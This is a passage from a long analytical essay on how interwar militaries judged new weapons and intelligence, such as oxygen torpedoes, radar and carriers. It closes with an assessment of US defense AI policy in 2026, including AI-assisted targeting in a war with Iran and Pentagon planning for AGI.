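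In Mahnken's clearest example of influence, American observation of Japanese landings in China affected the design of American landing craft. At Shanghai in 1937, a marine lieutenant, Victor Krulak, photographed Japanese boats with a bow that dropped to form a ramp. When he came home two years later, by his own account, he found his report in a navy file with a note in the margin calling its author a nut. He built a model of the boat and showed it to senior marines himself.

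### Japanese torpedoes and aircraft

Japan kept its secrets much better than Germany did. Its navy hid the 18.1-inch guns of the Yamato class so well that American intelligence thought the ships had 16-inch guns for most of the war. Forest reports Mahnken's view that Japanese secrecy left large gaps in the evidence, which American officers filled with their preconceptions about Japan.

The best example is Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen. Ordinary torpedoes used compressed air, which is only about a fifth oxygen. A flask of pure oxygen holds nearly five times as much oxygen at the same pressure, so the torpedo could carry more fuel and go farther, and it left hardly any trail of bubbles. Pure oxygen also explodes easily, and neither the British nor the American navy had made a practical torpedo that used it. The Japanese had one by the mid-1930s that could run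 about 22,000 yards at nearly 50 knots, while the standard American destroyer torpedo could run 6,000 yards at 45 knots.

In 1940 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Henri Smith-Hutton, passed on a report of a large Japanese torpedo driven by oxygen. The Bureau of Ordnance, which designed the navy's torpedoes, did not believe it. On the night of 30 November 1942, off Guadalcanal, Japanese destroyers hit four American cruisers with these torpedoes and sank one. The American commander, Carleton Wright, reported afterward that the enemy ships had probably been too far away to hit his cruisers with torpedoes like the American ones, so he suspected submarines.

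The navy made a similar assumption about Pearl Harbor. In February 1941 it advised its commanders that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water, because a torpedo dives deep before it levels off. Pearl Harbor is only about 40 feet deep. In June Washington warned that newer American and British torpedoes dived less and that no anchorage should be considered safe just because it was shallow. The fleet still put no torpedo nets around its battleships. The Japanese fitted wooden fins to their torpedoes to keep them from diving too deep.

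The British also failed to use accurate information about the Zero fighter. A Zero came down in China in May 1941, and a good description of its performance reached the British in Singapore. The RAF headquarters there had no intelligence staff, and nobody passed the description on to the pilots who would soon fight the Zero in slower planes.

Racial prejudice made such reports easier to dismiss. In 1935 the British naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Vivian, wrote that the Japanese had slow brains, which he blamed on the strain of learning thousands of Chinese characters in childhood. The American writer Fletcher Pratt wrote in 1939 that Japanese men made poor pilots because of their eyesight and sense of balance. Anyone who believed this had little reason to ask how well Japanese aircrews had done in China. But the Bureau of Ordnance also had a technical reason for its doubts, and the Germans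 made a very similar mistake about Britain, so prejudice was not the only cause.

### The airship LZ 130 and the British towers

By 1939 the Chain Home radar towers were in plain view on the English coast. Most German intelligence officers thought they were for communications, but Wolfgang Martini, the head of the Luftwaffe's signals branch, suspected radar. *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, recounts how he persuaded Göring to lend him an airship. Göring suggested an airplane, but Martini replied that only an airship could stay in one place long enough to record the signals properly.

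The airship LZ 130 probably flew the two missions in July and August 1939. Its flight list shows a 45-hour trip over the North Sea in mid-July and a 48-hour trip up the British coast from 2 to 4 August, but no flight in May. The American article and Ridley's *Generalleutnant Wolfgang Martini's 3rd Abteilung* both date the first mission to May 1939 and name LZ 130's predecessor, the old Graf Zeppelin, LZ 127, which had been out of service since 1937.

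British radar stations from Essex to Scotland tracked the airship along the coast on its August flight. According to Bournemouth University, the echo was so large that operators first took it for 50 to 100 aircraft, apparently flying at only 60 miles an hour. The Germans reported that they had found no sign of a working radar system.

Winston Churchill later wrote that the British had switched their radar off, which cannot be right if the stations tracked the airship. Ernst Breuning, who ran the radio work on board, blamed the failure on Martini, whose service was transmitting strong test pulses that drowned the receivers at wavelengths of 10 to 12 meters, the band Chain Home used. Martini said after the war that the crew had picked up signals but decided they had nothing to do with radar, because German sets used much shorter waves. Chain Home's pulses were also synchronized with the mains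 electricity supply, so they could sound like interference from power lines.

Both explanations may be true. If Martini's is, the Germans heard the radar signals but dismissed them because they assumed that any competent engineer would have built radar the way Germans did. The failed flights left Martini convinced but without proof, and Ridley writes that Göring thought Martini was exaggerating the importance of his work to advance his career. After France fell, German listening posts on the Channel coast confirmed that Martini had been right.

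### The Luftwaffe's assessment of July 1940

By then the Luftwaffe's intelligence department had written its assessment of the RAF, dated 16 July 1940 and translated in an appendix to *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain*. The department's head, Joseph Schmid, had directed a 1939 study that found Britain very vulnerable from the air. The 1940 paper credits the RAF with 50 fighter squadrons of about 18 aircraft each, or 900 fighters, three-quarters of them ready to fly. The resulting total of 675 ready fighters was close to the truth. The paper's ratio of three Hurricanes to two Spitfires was also about right.

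The assessment was much further off about production. Schmid put British output at 180 to 300 fighters a month and expected it to fall. WW2 Today's *The Role Of Intelligence In The Battle Of Britain* gives the real figure as more than 450. Over the four months of the battle, the difference was at least 600 fighters, almost as many as Schmid thought the RAF had ready at the start.

The paper does not mention radar, the filter room or ground control of fighters. It describes British command as inflexible, with formations "rigidly attached to their home bases" and controlled mostly by station commanders who no longer flew. Schmid was recognizably describing the Dowding system, but he did not know its purpose. Squadrons did depend on controllers at fixed airfields, and this was the system's strength. He concluded that Britain's air defenses were inadequate and that the Luftwaffe could win a decisive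 victory that year.

Secrecy does not fully explain the omission. Schmid's and Martini's departments rarely worked together, though both came under the operations staff, and more than a dozen other German agencies also collected intelligence and competed with one another. Schmid had a reputation for writing reports that pleased Göring. Ridley adds that the Luftwaffe had not worked out how to use radar in its own air defense, so it had no reason to ask how an enemy might use it. This fits Mahnken's finding that a service rarely notices what it is not working on itself.

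During the battle, Martini's listeners discovered that British controllers were passing radar information to fighters by radio. Schmid took this as further evidence that the British system was rigid and expected mass attacks to overwhelm it, although large formations were easier for radar to detect. The British also kept transmitting from damaged stations that could no longer receive echoes. This persuaded the Germans that bombing the stations did little good, and they stopped.

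Feedback from the fighting was too poor to correct the assessment. After the raids of 17 August, Schmid's department counted 11 British airfields as permanently destroyed, when all were still in use. It also overestimated British losses by a factor of three or four. Combined with the low estimate of production, these errors made the RAF seem to be running out of aircraft.

### Were the analysts or their readers to blame?

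One could argue in defense of the intelligence officers that they were often right on the evidence they had, and that the people who read their reports did not use them. Smith's work on the panzer divisions, the description of the Zero and a British case involving German radar all strongly support this. After the crew of the Graf Spee sank their ship off Montevideo in December 1939, a British radar expert, Labouchere Bainbridge-Bell, climbed the wreck, recognized a radar aerial and reported it. Hardly anyone in London took notice, and some British officials still doubted in early 1941 that Germany had radar at all.

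That episode also complicates a comparison in the radar study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which says that the Germans were complacent about their lead while the British assumed from the start that German science was very good. British scientists may well have assumed this when they planned their next sets, but the British organization as a whole took more than a year to accept a correct report about German radar.

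Some skepticism was reasonable, because officers received many reports of marvelous weapons and most were false. Suppose one such report in 20 describes a real weapon, and a real weapon is four times as likely as a rumor to produce a report as detailed as the one from Tokyo. The odds that the Tokyo report is true then rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 percent. On these numbers, the Bureau of Ordnance was right to think that the oxygen torpedo probably did not exist.

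But the bureau could have acted on the report without believing it. It could have asked the attaché for more information, tested whether oxygen was really impractical, or warned destroyer captains to keep their distance until it knew. If the burden of such precautions was a hundredth of the harm from being surprised, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1 percent, for taking them. The report had a 17 percent chance of being true, so they were well worth taking.

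The defense is weakest for Schmid. His paper was wrong about matters that another department of the same staff was investigating, and he did not ask that department about them. Göring was a bad reader of intelligence, but Schmid had already left out most of what a better reader would have needed.

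## Which organizational features went with sound judgment

The Bureau of Ordnance and Joseph Schmid's department both could have used better information than they did. Other services in the same years actively looked for problems with their own weapons. Historians have offered many explanations for the difference, and six name features specific enough to check against all the cases. The table shows whether each feature was present when the service made its main decisions.

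| Case | Specific problem | Trials | Careers for specialists | Outside scientists and industry | One authority | Older methods kept | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | good |
| Tanks, Britain | no | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | poor |
| Tanks, France | yes | no | partly | yes | no | yes | poor |
| Tanks, Soviet Union | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | mixed |
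| Tanks, United States | no | partly | no | partly | no | yes | poor |
| Carriers, United States | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | good |
| Carriers, Japan | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | mixed |
| Carriers, Britain | yes | partly | no | partly | no | yes | mixed |
| Radar, Britain | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | good |
| Radar, Germany | no | no | partly | yes | no | yes | poor |
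| Radar, Japan | no | no | unclear | partly | no | yes | poor |
| Airships, United States | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | good |
| Tankettes, Italy | partly | no | partly | yes | no | yes | poor |
| Bombers without escorts, Britain and United States | no | no | yes | partly | no | no | poor |

"Trials" means tests that could embarrass the weapon's sponsors. "One authority" means a single command over everything that had to work together, including units from other branches or services. The last column rates decisions by the evidence available at the time, so a service can get a good mark for a weapon that failed.

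### Reasons for the contested entries

The US Navy gets a good mark for airships because it bought only two large ones, kept its cruisers and stopped soon after losing the second airship. The mark for British radar applies only to daytime defense. The German tank force's judgment was sound for a campaign against France, but Murray points out that Germany had prepared for a war in Central Europe and lacked the supply and intelligence organizations for anything larger. Its mark would be lower if assessed at the end of 1941.

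The British tank enthusiasts get a "no" for working on a specific problem because they proposed one force for a great war, colonial revolts and riots. The "no" for German radar applies to home defense, since the navy had a clear use for radar in aiming its guns. Murray argues that British and American airmen planned against a generic enemy. The Americans modeled their industrial targets on their own economy, which had different weak points from Germany's. Murray's claim is more debatable for Britain, because the RAF had Germany in mind from 1934, though it had not worked out how crews would find a German factory at night.

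British tanks get a "partly" for trials because the 1927 force did lose an exercise, but nobody tested tanks properly against guns, and the 1934 umpires favored the infantry. Small air groups limited what the British could learn from their carriers. A senior Japanese officer reportedly overruled the umpire in the Midway war game. German maneuvers included radar, but the Luftwaffe did not seriously test the link between radar and fighters before the war.

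Officers' careers are harder to classify. The Royal Tank Corps gave its officers units to command, but Murray contrasts the troubled careers of Fuller and Hobart with Guderian's rapid rise. Japan put Nagumo Chuichi, a torpedo specialist, in charge of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Soviet tank officers had excellent career prospects until Stalin began having them executed.

Contact with industry did not always help. Italy gets a "yes" for contact because its army worked closely with Fiat and Ansaldo, but the two firms' near monopoly left the army with little choice of tanks. The US Army bought only a few of the inventor Walter Christie's fast tanks, while the Soviets built thousands of copies.

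The "one authority" entries depend on which units had to fight together. Dowding had operational control of the army's anti-aircraft guns as well as his fighters. The Soviet air force belonged to the army. German tank commanders could not give the Luftwaffe orders, but the army and the air force cooperated closely.

British armor gets a "partly" for older methods because, according to Kuo, the army kept its infantry and artillery but hardly trained them to work with fast tanks. The bomber gets a "no" because, according to Murray, neither air force could properly carry out reconnaissance, attack supply lines or give troops close support in the early years of the war.

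### Features that separate the good cases from the rest

Sound judgment went most closely with trials that could embarrass the sponsors. All four cases with a good mark for judgment had such trials, and none of the other ten fully did. If the four good marks had been assigned at random among the fourteen cases, the chance of their matching the four cases with this feature would have been 1 in 1,001.

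That figure depends heavily on two choices. If the airships get a poor mark because they failed, and the British tank exercises count as full trials because the tanks lost in 1927, then three good marks have to fall among five cases with trials. That would happen by chance about once in 36 tries. With six features to compare, it would not be very surprising if at least one matched that closely by chance.

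Trials also plausibly help because an organization can learn from the results even if its leaders were not right beforehand. At Newport in the early 1920s, a group of students told Captain Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department, that they believed there were better methods and meant to find them. Laning backed them and let them use aircraft fairly freely in the games, within limits set by real aviators. In a game late in 1923, one side launched 200 planes and damaged the other side's carriers and a battleship.

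Magula's dissertation, *The Innovation Gamble* (2026), provides independent support from eight cases, six of them American programs after 1945. Magula found that services were more likely to keep an innovation if they had tested it before committing and controlled all the parts that had to change together. Keeping an innovation is slightly different from judging it soundly, because a service can keep a bad idea for years. But the later cases make it less likely that the pattern is limited to the interwar period.

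Magula's second feature resembles the "one authority" column, where three of the four good cases get a "yes" and the fourth a "partly". Only two of the other ten cases get a "yes". Merging organizations is not enough to create one authority. When Britain put nearly all its military aircraft under one service in 1918, it separated carrier planes from the fleet they had to fight with.

All the good cases had a specific problem to solve, but so did four of the others. Murray considers the importance of a clearly defined enemy one of the main lessons of the period, and David Johnson (2018), in *An Army Caught in the Middle*, blames the lack of one for the US Army's poor record with tanks. France is a counterexample, since no army had a clearer enemy and it still prepared badly. A specific problem probably helps mainly by providing something to measure in trials, such as the minutes a fighter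 needs to reach a bomber.

Keeping older methods was even more common, with a "yes" in all four good cases and eight of the others, so an observer could not have used it to identify which services were judging well. Its absence is more informative, because the two cases without a full "yes", British tanks and unescorted bombers, are the clearest examples of giving up too much for a new weapon. Careers for specialists and contact with industry were also fairly common in both groups.

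Senior backing, enthusiasm and visionary officers explain very little about which organizations judged well. Moffett backed carriers and airships with the same energy. Milne supported the British tank experiments, Trenchard championed the bomber, and Tukhachevsky had one of the most complete theories of armored war. De Gaulle was a visionary, but his proposal made it harder to get agreement on tanks in France.

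Even serious military education appears in both groups. Murray reports that the entrance exam for German general staff training eliminated more than 95 percent of candidates, and that nearly half of those admitted failed the course. The French army also took its staff college very seriously, but the high command dictated what the college taught.

### Posen, Rosen and Kier across the cases

Posen's theory best fits British fighter defense. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* notes that Inskip bought more fighters than the RAF had requested. The growing threat from Germany explains the timing. Politicians who fear a threat can force a service to change, but they may not know which change it needs, and elsewhere they often made matters worse. The US Congress gave tanks to the infantry, French deputies shortened conscript service, and Stalin killed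 the leading advocate of deep battle. The German army wrote its combined-arms manual in 1921 without ministers telling it to.

Rosen's theory fits American carriers well, apart from the 1926 law and the retraining of older officers. The bomber is a much bigger problem for Rosen's theory. The RAF had a respected chief with a new theory of victory, and promotion favored officers who believed in it. Rosen thought a peacetime innovation needed these conditions, but in the RAF they protected a wrong belief. Timing is a smaller problem. The first panzer divisions went to war within four years of their creation, and British radar within five years of its first test. That is too little time for lieutenants to become generals, though both innovations built on older organizations.

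Kier's theory has trouble with services that judged one thing well and another badly, because a single service culture can't easily explain both. The RAF produced both Dowding's air defense and the forecasts of mass death from bombing. The US Navy used its carriers imaginatively but never assigned anyone on the fleet's staffs to work out what the airship Macon was for. Kier could answer that fighter and bomber officers had different cultures, which is probably true. But researchers would then have to identify each culture before looking at what its officers decided, or the explanation would fit any result.

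Anyone who uses the three scholars' theories to recommend how a service should be run is using them to predict good judgment, which the scholars did not set out to do.

### Krepinevich's synthesis and its critics

In *The Origins of Victory* (2023), Andrew Krepinevich tried to find what successful military innovators had in common. He studied the British navy's fast, heavily gunned battleships before the First World War, German tank and air attacks, American carriers, and American precision bombing after the Vietnam War. Todd (2024), in *Guest Book Review*, lists several of the attributes Krepinevich identified, including a guiding vision of what the service is trying to do, an unusually long-serving leader such as Moffett, and a new measure of effectiveness. The US Air Force, for example, stopped counting the aircraft in a strike and started counting the weapons it could put on target.

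Krepinevich based this list on organizations that had succeeded, as shown by the passages from his conclusion quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *A disruptive path to victory in The Origins of Victory* (2024). The RAF had some of the same features and still misjudged the effects of bombing. Trenchard led it from 1919 to 1930, almost as long as Moffett led his bureau, and had as clear a vision as anyone. His planners also adopted a new measure, casualties per ton of bombs, but their figure turned out to be about three times too high, which suggests that a new measure is useful only if people keep checking it.

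The historian Richard Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, accepts much of Krepinevich's account of modern warfare but finds the history "far from clear-cut". He notes that Britain's new battleships fought an indecisive battle at Jutland in 1916, and that Germany's enemies soon copied its methods with far more tanks and aircraft. Germany also pioneered guided weapons and rockets during the Second World War, but they did not help it. Overy goes too far in saying that the Americans imitated Japanese carrier warfare, since Reeves developed American methods for handling planes on the carrier Langley in the 1920s. His claim is stronger for fleets of many carriers, which Japan assembled first.

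A reviewer in the London Review of Books thinks Krepinevich gives technology too much credit. The reviewer attributes German success mainly to the freedom of junior commanders, and American success at Midway largely to codebreaking. He or she also describes the American precision bombing doctrine of the 1930s as a revolution that failed. Adding that failure to Krepinevich's four cases would have been a much harder test of his list.

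Matthew Tattar, a professor at the US Naval War College, doubts that being first matters much. The Signal (2025) summarizes his argument that armed forces imitate and counter new weapons so quickly that the advantage doesn't last. This is right about long wars, but France had only six weeks to copy the Germans. The British had longer in the desert, and an ocean protected the United States while it learned.

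Krepinevich also gave Congress advice that fits the interwar cases poorly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*, he and other witnesses told a House committee that armed forces must be willing to discard even doctrines that had worked, because those that refuse lose. None of the services with a good mark in the table discarded its old doctrines before the new weapon had proved itself. The German army kept its ordinary infantry and artillery, and Murray credits much of its success in 1940 to their cooperation with the panzer divisions.

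### Few cases and many other explanations

Fourteen cases are too few to separate six features from each other, let alone from everything else that differed between countries. The cases also overlap. Moffett's bureau ran both the carriers and the airships, so two of the four good marks come largely from one organization.

Historians chose most of the cases because something memorable happened, and they usually described the organization after they knew the result. A historian who knows about Midway may see candor at Newport where they would see ordinary staff work in a navy that lost. The table has the same weakness. In a better study, one group of historians would classify the trials from prewar documents, with the outcomes removed, and another group would judge the decisions.

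Geography and strategy may explain part of what looks like good organization. Britain could concentrate on air defense because the Channel protected it from tanks. The Strategy Bridge observes that an aggressor can identify its requirements more easily because it chooses whom to attack. Germany therefore had a specific problem to prepare for partly because of Hitler's plans. Its aircraft suited those plans so closely that its main fighter carried too little fuel for a long fight over England.

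Money is a less convincing explanation. The German and American armies were about the same size in the 1920s and both were short of funds, yet only the Germans developed combined-arms warfare. But the Americans faced no comparable threat, and their small posts lay thousands of miles apart.

Defeat may make an honest review more likely, but it does not guarantee one. Many writers suppose that Germany learned more because it had lost in 1918, but the German navy had lost too, and Murray argues that it did not study its own performance honestly. The American army in France had won, and it still carried out a major study of the war.

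### Telling reasoned doubt from reflex at the time

Observers in the 1930s did not know how any of these weapons would perform in the next war, but they could still see some signs of good and bad reasoning. Most of these signs apply to enthusiasts as well as doubters.

The best sign of sound judgment is whether doubters named the evidence that would change their minds. Captain Alfred Johnson did so in 1921, when he wrote that armored ships far from shore would be in little danger until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. Dowding asked for a demonstration of radar in 1935 and released the money when he got one. Major General John Herr, the last chief of the US cavalry, objected to mechanization in terms that no trial could have answered: "When better roller skates are made, Cavalry horses will wear them." David Johnson writes that Herr's main innovation was to carry horses on tractor-trailers,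 and that he never questioned what the horses would do on the battlefield.

Naming the evidence that would settle a question helps only if someone can obtain it in time. Until December 1941, aircraft alone had never sunk a battleship that was under way and fighting back, but a navy that waited for such a sinking as proof might get it only by losing a ship of its own.

Another sign of sound judgment is whether people held old and new weapons to the same standard. In 1925 the US Navy's General Board examined the accuracy of bombers closely but trusted anti-aircraft guns on the evidence of practice fire at a towed cloth sleeve. British tank enthusiasts did the reverse, doubting anti-tank guns but trusting exercises in which flags represented those guns.

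Another clue is whether estimates changed. The bomb damage assumed in the Newport rules fell and then rose again between 1925 and 1937, which suggests that the staff were unsure and kept studying the question. The British figure of fifty casualties per ton stayed in use for about fifteen years. Christopher Tuck, who teaches strategic studies at King's College London, cites research by Dietrich Dörner in which people who made better decisions changed course less often but asked "why" more often and tested their ideas more rigorously. So a service that rarely changes its plans may still be reasoning well if it keeps checking its reasons for them.

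We can also judge doubters by what they were willing to fund. Someone who thinks a new weapon will probably fail should usually still want a small experiment. So even though money was short, the US Army's decision to break up its mechanized forces is hard to defend as caution.

Finally, an observer could check whether junior officers were free to disagree. In 1936 General Gamelin ordered French officers to get the high command's approval before publishing articles or books. One of them, André Beaufre, later recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". The silence was not complete, as the 1936 debate in the infantry's journal shows, but officers had good reason to be careful.

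One officer's dismissive remark is weak evidence about a whole service. After watching an experiment with tanks, Gerd von Rundstedt, a future field marshal, reportedly told Guderian that it was "all nonsense", but the German army continued its trials. Herr had more power to obstruct, because the branch he ran controlled half of the American army's mechanization. He kept that power until 1940, when George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, created the Armored Force over his objections.

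## How defense institutions have responded to advanced AI

The US Navy of the 1930s learned to get the most out of one carrier without working out how to fight with several. Similarly, a military today can adopt existing AI quickly and still have no plan for AGI. Complaints that the armed forces are behind on AI often treat slow adoption and the lack of an AGI plan as the same problem. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has pushed hard to adopt commercial models, but its public work on AGI consists mainly of a committee that Congress told it to set up.

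### The January strategy and the June memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, created seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another develops AI agents to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, and a third improves simulations. Two more deal with intelligence and deterrence. The sixth gives AI models to all three million military and civilian staff, and the seventh builds agents for office work. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration by its intended users.

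Under the strategy, the Pentagon's AI office must also deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying, "we are blowing up these barriers." He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring.

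Hegseth justified the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not explain what he meant by alignment, but his argument has the same form as the earlier formula, with a late shift doing more harm than a premature one. Its weakness is that he applied one judgment to every use. A bad model does far more harm picking targets than drafting memos, so the two uses should have very different thresholds for adoption.

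President Trump followed on 5 June with a memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay" and to update their procurement within 120 days. Defense and intelligence officials have the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of outside experts, more intelligence on foreign AI and, if Congress funds it, a test range.

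The published text of this memorandum does not require agencies to deploy new models within a month, although Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it does. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy, to which Courtney (2026), a naval officer, attributes it in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. The memorandum gives testing more weight than the strategy did. But Kane and Chaudhry reasonably complain that it leaves responsibility for safety unclear, because it assigns the writing of test methods without settling who will test each new model or how that testing will be funded.

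### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Kane and Chaudhry report that it helped produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the pace was more than double that of the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. In May the head of the Pentagon's AI office, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House committee that the campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare. He said the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

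The defense analyst John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, thinks the bombing campaign failed, as earlier attempts to win by bombing had. On the first day, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. According to Arquilla, the AI used data from before the school opened a decade ago, and nobody checked the latest satellite images. He blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each target got just under three minutes of thought, and that the Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds for each.

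That arithmetic holds only if the whole command decides on targets one at a time. If 50 teams had worked at once, each would have had well over two hours per target at the actual pace. But at 1,000 targets an hour, even 50 teams would have only three minutes per target. Arquilla's worry is therefore more convincing about the Air Force's goal than about what happened in Iran.

Stanley and Arquilla are also measuring different things. Software can find targets quickly even in a campaign whose aims bombing could never achieve, so the outcome of the war is weak evidence against Maven. A long target list is equally weak evidence in its favor. In 1941 the RAF learned how few of its crews got near their targets only when a civil servant compared photographs with the crews' reports. A similar check on Maven would count how many of its proposed targets were correctly identified and how many mistakes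 people caught before a strike. The number of strikes a day doesn't measure either. The campaign also doesn't show how Maven would perform against an enemy better able to attack its data and communications.

### Missed demonstrations, drones and an autonomy command

The first demonstrations of the seven projects were due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and said nothing about how the projects were going. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says it has since launched the battle-planning project with the command responsible for the Pacific and will deploy the first targeting agents within a year. Missing a six-month deadline is not very serious, but the silence is worse because the demonstrations were supposed to show whether the strategy was producing anything that worked.

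Adoption also looks slower outside the targeting cells. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to study eight bottlenecks facing military AI. He finds that most military AI still helps people sort through data for intelligence, targeting and supply, and that drones still need considerable help from their pilots. He thinks AI made the strikes on Iran much faster and more numerous but did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. He also considers a country unlikely to overcome entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base quickly in peacetime.

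Steckler argues that a war with a country like China would remove many of these obstacles, but perhaps too late. The United States could not quickly replace the Chinese parts in its drones, build factories for them, and redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply around them. The US Army created its Armored Force in July 1940, more than two years before its tanks fought the Germans, and Steckler doubts that the next war will allow as much time. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, similarly criticizes slow purchases of new technology and slow use of battlefield lessons in training.

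On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, notes that the command will not have to start from scratch. The interwar record suggests that such a command could help or do harm. Dowding's Fighter Command linked units that had to work together, whereas the creation of the RAF in 1918 separated carrier aircraft from the fleet. A drone command will probably do more good if its units train constantly with the soldiers and ships they are meant to support.

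### What the Pentagon has done about AGI

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds (2025) introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress included a version of it in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December, but removed "General" from the committee's name. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officer of each service.

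The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how commanders could override such systems. The law requires a public report by 31 January 2027 and expires at the end of that year.

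These are sensible tasks, and the members are senior enough to act on the answers. The law required the committee to meet at least twice between April and the end of September, but there seems to be no public record of its work. Senior officials often meet in private, so the January report will be better evidence of what the committee has done than the lack of a public record. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions AGI in its public text, though both provide for classified annexes.

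In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the 2027 defense act in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan 2026). The initiative would define levels of AGI in advance, run war games on how AGI could cause a crisis or upset existing war plans, and write plans for responding. It would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project. The proposal was not law in mid-October. At that point the House had passed a defense bill and a Senate committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026).

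The US government has adopted the term "super intelligence". On 29 September it announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but did not change the office's mission (Military AI, 2026, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*).

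Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. An official who promises to put super intelligence in the hands of the troops may simply mean a chatbot. The new name is not itself a plan for AGI, and it may make real plans harder to recognize.

All of this evidence is American, so it can't show what British or Chinese planners expect from AGI. Chinese scholars follow the American documents closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) discussed the June memorandum less than three weeks after Trump signed it. But a university's reading of an American document reveals little about what China's armed forces plan to do.

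### Does waiting for AGI get in the way?

Richard Danzig, who was secretary of the navy under President Clinton, thinks that talk of AGI can worsen the Pentagon's main problem, which is passivity. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he said that officials partly excuse their passivity by saying that AGI will change everything. He expects AI to stay "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and says that AGI will not arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything else away. He argues that the Pentagon is already alert to AI and now needs to act.

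Danzig's best example of the danger of waiting comes from the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, which the Nobel Prize winner Joshua Lederberg called a fantasy. He sees the same danger in software security. Whoever first uses AI to find flaws can repair their own systems or break into an enemy's, but this advantage soon fades, and a service that waits for AGI will miss it.

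Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and was one of the interviewers, had seen the opposite mistake more often. Officials told him they understood that AI was a very big deal, then predicted that it would speed up one process by 30 percent within 18 months. Danzig accepted this as part of the same problem. The British navy similarly saw carriers as a better way to find the enemy for its battleships.

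Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the armed forces should become "AGI ready" now rather than wait for AGI. He reasons that if AGI makes clever designs plentiful, factories, laboratories, test ranges and satellite links will be scarce, and these take time to build. Most of them would be useful even if AGI came late or not at all, so the loss from preparing too early would be fairly small.

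Danzig's main recommendations, more expertise at senior levels and closer ties to AI companies, would also help in either case. But a commander would still not know what to do if a rival reached AGI first. War games could explore that question at little expense, as the Naval War College's games did for aircraft that did not yet exist. A few dozen people studying AGI would hardly slow the purchase of today's models. Danzig is right that AGI is a bad excuse for delay, but that is no reason to neglect planning for it.

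Danzig also thinks that Congress is better at slowing or speeding up change than at directing it. In his view, real change needs determined civilian leaders who work with open-minded officers and promote people who understand the technology. This view combines Posen's theory with Rosen's. It also suggests that the steering committee will matter only if Hegseth and his deputies want it to.

### Singer and Daniels on the interwar lessons

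Singer also used the interwar years to advise the Pentagon. His *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years*, written during the budget cuts of the early 2010s, is about drones, cyberwar and lasers, not modern AI. He told the services to keep experimenting when money is short, protect new ideas from established interests, and reward officers who choose new fields. He noted that Air Force drone officers were about 13 percent less likely than their peers to reach major. He preferred Moffett, who changed the navy from within, to Mitchell, who made too many enemies.

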